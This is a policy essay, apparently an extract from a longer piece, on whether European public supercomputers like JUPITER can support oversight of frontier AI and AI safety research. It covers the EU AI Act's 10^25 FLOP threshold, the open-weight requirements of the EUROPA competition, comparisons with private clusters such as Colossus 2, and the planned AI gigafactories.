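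Only the last condition bears directly on safety, and its effect depends on the arithmetic in the previous section. The extra duties for models with systemic risk apply only if EUROPA's model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it anyway. Otherwise, EUROPA could train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on public machines and meet this condition without any adversarial testing.

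The condition still has some effect, because a competition rule can apply earlier than the Act, which would bind the provider anyway once the model was on the market. The rule might oblige EUROPA to follow the Act during training, when a developer could otherwise try to rely on the research exclusion. The organisers could presumably also withdraw computing time from a winner that broke the rules, which would be faster than imposing a fine.

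EU control also has some indirect value for safety, because European regulators can inspect and penalise a company based in the EU more easily than one on another continent. But the condition sets no standard for how carefully the company must work, and the organisers presented it as a matter of sovereignty. When EUROPA won, the European Commission quoted its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen on building AI with "openness, trust and strategic autonomy at its core".

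Openness requirements have become stricter. The earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, which was for models with at least 30 billion parameters, let winners either release their models under a non-commercial open-source licence or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. EUROPA must release its weights. The European Commission expects public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe to use the result (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026).

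### Open weights end the operator's control

Once EUROPA publishes its weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy the model, run it and retrain it. EuroHPC will be unable to recall the copies or stop someone from removing the safeguards. This seriously weakens the oversight argument, because an operator's power over a model comes from controlling the chips, and users of a published model can run it on their own.

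One reply is that the operator should use its power before release, because it loses that power afterwards. EuroHPC could require an independent evaluation of the finished model and allow publication only if the results were acceptable. This would work in principle, but "open weights" would no longer be an unconditional requirement, and the organisers would have to decide in advance what happens to a publicly funded model that fails.

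Another reply is that openness is itself a form of oversight, since thousands of outsiders can look for faults that the developer missed. The faults they find may lead to better versions of the model later, but the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Sieker and colleagues propose a principle of "reciprocity", under which those who benefit from public AI resources ensure that the products they build follow the same rules. A licence could require this. The requirement might influence companies with reputations to protect, but it would have little effect on anonymous users with harmful aims.

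The loss of control adds little danger if equally capable open models are already available. The risk is greatest if EUROPA achieves the competition's goal of outperforming the state of the art, because its model could then have abilities that no earlier open model had.

### What researchers gain

Public compute could widen research access without controlling anyone. Davies and Vipra describe a "compute divide" between a few rich companies and everyone else, which has shut universities out of much of the research on advanced language models. Talented researchers leave for industry, so fewer people can assess the companies' models independently. Work with little commercial value, including some AI safety research, may not get done.

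Access to a company's finished model solves only part of this problem. Researchers can send the model questions and study its answers, but they usually can't find out why it behaves as it does. Suppose they suspect that stories about rebellious machines in the training data make a model more likely to deceive its users. To test this, they would need enough compute to train two models, using the same data except for those stories, and compare them.

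The compute required is modest by JUPITER's standards. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. A small language model has achieved 30% utilisation on JUPITER, calculated with the same formula, and at that rate the training would take about 20,000 GPU-hours. Training ten versions on different data would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, which is a tenth of EuroLLM's grant and about 0.1% of what JUPITER can supply in a year.

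Researchers can also start from models that others have trained on public machines, if the developers release more than the weights. Sieker and colleagues cite OLMo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained using the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and released with its training data. They also cite Alia, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built on its own machine, MareNostrum 5. OpenEuroLLM promises to publish its data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. When a model's training data is available, a researcher who notices odd behaviour can search the data for its source. None of these projects is mainly a safety study, but each gives safety researchers material that a closed model doesn't.

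Publishing everything about a model doesn't strictly require a public machine. Sieker and colleagues note that the Allen Institute has also trained OLMo on Google's infrastructure. The institute published everything by choice, and a public operator could fund a project that published very little. As with oversight, the research benefit depends on the conditions of access.

Scale is a more serious limitation. A result from a model with 7 billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger, and the most worrying behaviours may appear only in the larger one. Repeating the experiment with just two versions of a model the size of Switzerland's Apertus, which took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, would use about 12 million. That is almost 6% of JUPITER's annual capacity, more than twice the share of EuroHPC's computing time that EUROPA can receive.

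Whittlestone and colleagues favour public compute but concede that it may not be the most direct way to examine frontier models. They recommended that the British service offer researchers access to companies' own models as well as computing time. Davies and Vipra report that the US National AI Research Resource also subsidises access to private models. Researchers need such access to test how a frontier model behaves, and training compute to run controlled experiments on the causes of model behaviour.

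### Computing time for safety work

Safety researchers' access to public machines depends on how operators allocate computing time. Davies and Vipra list AI safety research among the strengths of services designed for AI, such as the UK's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. They place EuroHPC among the general-purpose services, whose strengths are science, support for small companies and digital sovereignty. JUPITER has the chips for safety research, but safety researchers must compete for time on it with climate scientists, chemists and other AI projects.

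Researchers' most obvious route to public compute is EuroHPC's call for AI in science, which EuroHPC JU (2025) describes as having "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". Universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies can all apply, so a national AI safety body probably could too. Money for the researchers themselves may come from elsewhere. CORDIS lists a 2027 Horizon Europe funding topic that covers the safety of frontier models, including the risks of building them into AI agents.

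The AI Office can now demand a model's weights from a provider, but it would need a powerful machine to test a very large model independently. EuroHPC JU lists "Collaboration with AI Office" among the activities of its AI Factories, but this is not a commitment to reserve computing time. The call for AI in science had six cut-off dates between February and mid-December 2026, about two months apart. That wait is reasonable for a university planning an experiment, but too long for a regulator investigating a dangerous model already in use.

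## The case that private clusters put frontier AI out of reach

Sceptics of public compute argue that an operator's conditions bind only those who apply to use its machines, and the companies that train the most capable models have no need to apply. If EuroHPC required an independent safety test before any run above 10^25 FLOP, EUROPA would have to comply, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep training on private machines without one. The rule would mostly affect consortia that already publish much of their work.

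Strict conditions could also drive away applicants who have money. EUROPA's prize is roughly 8 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, which would cost about $20 million at an assumed commercial price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Domyn, which leads the consortium, has raised over $1 billion. A company in that position would probably accept a modest safety condition to save the money, but unlike most university groups, it could afford to turn down the prize if the condition were onerous.

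A shortage of chips does not push frontier developers towards public machines either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic even uses Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor.

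### Who owns AI computing power

The best long-run evidence on who owns AI supercomputers comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. The study's dataset covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and draws on company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models. Each machine had AI chips on a single campus and, when it started operating, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

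Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the remainder had mixed ownership. The performance of the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of private to public performance doubles about every two years.

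The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues captured about half of Meta's capacity, for example, and none of Apple's. Adding one large machine could therefore noticeably change the shares. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing machines are probably mostly private. If so, the true private share is higher than the dataset shows.

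More recently, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total private share is at least that high, because the estimate leaves out every other company.

However, ownership data don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI separately estimated how much computing capacity five frontier developers use, measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of NVIDIA H100s that would have the same total peak speed. JUPITER's GPUs each have about the same peak speed as an H100, so the whole machine counts as about 23,500 H100-equivalents.

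| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Multiple of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 67 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 51 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 42 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 26 |

The estimates are rough. OpenAI's plausibly ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimates also include chips that answer users' questions as well as those that train models. But even the lowest plausible figure for SpaceXAI is 23 times JUPITER's.

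### JUPITER and Colossus 2

Colossus 2 holds an estimated 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is about 47 times JUPITER's capacity. The gap in electrical power is larger. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware, 86 times the roughly 11 MW that JUPITER uses.

The ratio of 47 is the better guide to training. The power comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the maximum draw of Colossus 2's hardware against JUPITER's typical consumption. Epoch AI's power estimates are also within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By November, that ranking listed a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's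 *AI data centers*.

At 40% utilisation, a training run using all of Colossus 2 would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six hours, compared with about twelve days for JUPITER. Companies usually divide such a site among many jobs, so few runs would go that fast.

The gap has widened quickly. Epoch AI estimates that when JUPITER opened in September 2025, the largest private data centre had about 13 times its capacity. The largest centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and if companies keep to their construction plans, it will pass 3 million H100-equivalents before the end of 2027. A new machine the size of JUPITER would then have less than 1% of the leader's performance, too little to qualify for Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

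### A single model needs less than the whole cluster

These ratios overstate the capacity needed to train one frontier model. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest private machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. On that basis, a public machine with a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity could be enough for a frontier run. That machine would still be almost five times as large as JUPITER.

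Companies can't easily devote all their chips to one training run, because they need them for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher named You on why developers had not attempted a 10^27 FLOP run of pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and would have had to use around half of them for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

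But some of that other work is necessary to build the model. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers use experiments to find out which designs and training methods work. A government with only enough compute for the final run would have to copy published methods or guess.

### What 10^25 FLOP still marks

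The EU's threshold was close to the frontier when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI used about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at an assumed utilisation of one-third would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. JUPITER could do that much in about 26 days at 40% utilisation, so it is big enough to train a frontier model of the GPT-4 era.

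Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, all of JUPITER would need about 20 months to match that. Other models may have used more, since many companies no longer disclose their training compute.

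Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, about 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The main argument for raising the threshold, as France and Germany have wanted, is that the AI Act's extra duties are meant for the most advanced models, and a model with a fiftieth of the leader's training compute is unlikely to be among them. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would also stop applying to almost anything trained on public machines. JUPITER would need about four months of exclusive use to reach that level, and EUROPA's prize would provide about an eighth of the compute.

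Improvements in efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the compute needed halved every year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A regulator worried about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, would then want a lower threshold each year. The case for raising it therefore depends on whether systemic risk means being among the most capable models or being able to cause a certain amount of harm. The Act's definition favours the first reading, but many of the dangers people worry about fit the second.

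Reinforcement learning makes compute a less reliable guide to either. In this stage, which usually follows pretraining, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This compute counts towards the AI Act's total. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning much more or much less than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can have very different abilities.

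The total is also harder to calculate. The 6 × P × D formula assumes that a model learns from every token it processes, but in reinforcement learning it may generate many attempts and learn from only some of them. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

These changes slightly weaken the sceptics' case. Someone with a modest grant of public computing time could start from a strong open-weight model and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at a particular task. The result might be more dangerous than a larger model trained from scratch, and a public operator would be well placed to ask about the project before granting the time. But the same person could rent the chips commercially.

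### Sharing JUPITER with the sciences

Not all of JUPITER's capacity is available for AI. StorageReview's *Supercomputers Are All the Buzz, and NVIDIA is Pushing the Buttons* lists climate modelling, quantum research, structural biology, engineering and astrophysics among its uses. The other users could probably tolerate a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take a few per cent of the machine's annual capacity. At 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 170% of that annual capacity.

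*ISC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports anecdotes that AI takes up to half the computing time at some other supercomputing centres. If Jülich reserved half of JUPITER for AI and gave all of that to one project, matching Grok 4 would take well over three years, and the model would be far out of date by then. Devoting the machine to one language model would also defeat much of its purpose, because governments bought it partly for science that companies with private data centres have little commercial reason to support.

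### Dependence on American technology

JUPITER's GPUs come from NVIDIA, an American company, so the US government could restrict Europe's access to their successors. US restrictions have already stopped several Chinese supercomputing centres from buying American processors. The US government would have more trouble disabling the chips now in Jülich.

China has shown that a country can build a leading supercomputer with mostly domestic technology, though the machine is less suited to AI. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes LineShine, the Chinese system at the top of the TOP500, as predominantly domestic. Its processors are almost as fast as an H100 in the 64-bit arithmetic used for simulation, and they draw similar power. In the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI, they are only about a quarter as fast.

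Public machines may still be useful as an emergency reserve. On 12 June 2026, Lockwood writes, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were then Anthropic's strongest models. The consensus at that month's supercomputing conference in Hamburg was that countries want their own AI machines so that, if they lost access to American models, they could run their own for defence, energy and other critical services. JUPITER could do this without matching Colossus 2, since running an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. But such a reserve would not help governments control how companies develop frontier AI.

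### How often public centres replace their hardware

Lockwood's main criticism of public centres, in *SC'25 recap* (2025), is that they have typically received a new machine about every five years and are "second in line" for new chips behind the big AI companies. JUPITER reached 1 exaFLOP/s in November 2025 with a three-year-old GPU design. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, had been shipping in volume for most of a year by then, but AI companies had taken most of the supply.

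Commercial operators can add chips in stages while a site is running. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 grew from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1.11 million in June 2026. JUPITER's building is a set of modules fitted closely around the machine, and Lockwood wondered whether the whole building would have to be retired with the computer after five to seven years.

At the growth rates that Pilz and colleagues measured, the performance of the leading private machine would grow about 140-fold over a five-year cycle, and that of the leading public machine about 25-fold. Even a public machine that matched the private leader on its first day would be far behind well before its replacement arrived.

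Lockwood has a professional interest in this comparison, having worked on AI supercomputers at Microsoft before joining VAST Data, which sells data storage to AI companies, but the dates are a matter of record. A fairer objection is that older chips remain useful. Colossus 1, which has H100s and other GPUs of the same generation as JUPITER's, is still in service, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Much safety research consists of controlled experiments on small models, and a three-year-old GPU is adequate for those.

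### What governments learn by running large machines

Another reply to the sceptics is that a government with its own machines learns enough to check companies' claims. Suppose a company reports that it trained a model on 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days and used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. That is 8% of the roughly 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP those chips could have performed at their peak. Engineers who have trained language models on JUPITER or Alps would expect a utilisation of 20% to 40%, or 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and would know to ask the company to explain the difference.

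*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, made a broader version of this argument for the US. It proposed that the government build its own AI capacity, partly so that agencies could better judge contractors' proposals and products. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood replied that governments can't simply buy the expertise, because leading AI companies pay far more and ambitious engineers dislike slow institutions. Lockwood also thought it unrealistic for a government to build frontier models for safety research, since it would be competing directly with the world's largest AI companies, and that partnering with them would achieve more.

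The point about frontier models is persuasive, because findings from a government's weaker model might not apply to the companies' best ones. The point about staff is less persuasive for Europe's supercomputing centres, which already employ people who can run thousands of GPUs. Lockwood challenged government laboratories to train a trillion-parameter model to completion instead of running a few steps and writing a paper. Switzerland has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model on Alps, and EUROPA's test model has almost a trillion parameters. Public institutions can evidently gain some experience with large models.

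Getting the engineers' expertise to the regulator is the harder problem. The engineers work in Jülich, Lugano or Kajaani, while the AI Office's small evaluation unit has to assess the companies' claims. Secondments between the two would cost very little compared with a new supercomputer. A regulator that relies on partnerships with companies for access may hesitate to antagonise them.

### Gigafactories and LUMI-AI

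The EU's most ambitious attempt to narrow the gap is its plan for AI gigafactories, and a call for them opened in July 2026. Lockwood reports that Evangelos Floros, EuroHPC's head of infrastructure, described them in 2025 as having "100,000 advanced AI processors". Colossus 2's first 110,000 Blackwell chips count as 278,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 similar chips would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost eleven times JUPITER's capacity and just under a quarter of Colossus 2's current capacity.

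Such a site would substantially expand what Europe could train. At 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in just over a day and match Grok 4's training compute in about two months. But the largest training runs will keep growing while it is being built. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by the start of 2028, about fifteen times as many as the gigafactory would have. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million. Newer chips would make a gigafactory more powerful than estimated here, but they would also make competing clusters more powerful.

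A gigafactory would also be less public than JUPITER. Floros spoke of a "need for public-private partnerships", because governments can't pay for such sites alone. Private investors will want to sell computing time, so the benefit to public research depends on how much of it the contracts reserve for public users. If they received a fifth, for example, they would have computing time equal to about two JUPITERs. That would be very useful for universities and safety researchers, but still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses.

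The contracts also affect oversight. If a private company ran the site, a public body might be only one of its customers, unable to see what the others were training. The public funders could instead require every user to accept conditions, such as reporting large training runs. Commercial developers would then face rules like those that now apply only to applicants for public time. Developers who objected could still use an ordinary cloud company, so the conditions would work best if the law imposed similar ones everywhere.

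LUMI-AI, the supercomputer EuroHPC plans for Finland alongside the existing LUMI, follows the older model of a publicly owned machine with publicly allocated time. EuroHPC could therefore attach conditions to its use more easily than at a gigafactory. LUMI-AI would need about 111,000 H100-equivalents to have a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. It can give European researchers newer hardware and relieve some of the demand for JUPITER, but one more public machine won't lead frontier developers to apply for public computing time.

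### Reaching private clusters through law

Governments can estimate the size of data centres they don't own. Epoch AI does this from satellite images, building permits, company filings and the size of cooling equipment, in China as well as in the US. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and more than three times the capacity of JUPITER. A government could use the same methods and add confidential information from electricity suppliers.

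Satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government needs the legal power to demand records to find that out. The AI Act already gives the Commission such powers over providers once they place a model on the EU market, wherever their chips are. Governments could also require the owners of large clusters to report their biggest customers, as Whittlestone and colleagues proposed for sellers of compute. Concentrated ownership would make this easier, because rules for five companies would cover about 71% of the world's AI compute.

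However, all five are American. The EU can impose conditions on their business in Europe, but it would struggle to inspect a cluster in Tennessee or Indiana without American cooperation. It has the least power over a model that a company trains and uses entirely within the US, and buying more supercomputers for Jülich wouldn't change that.
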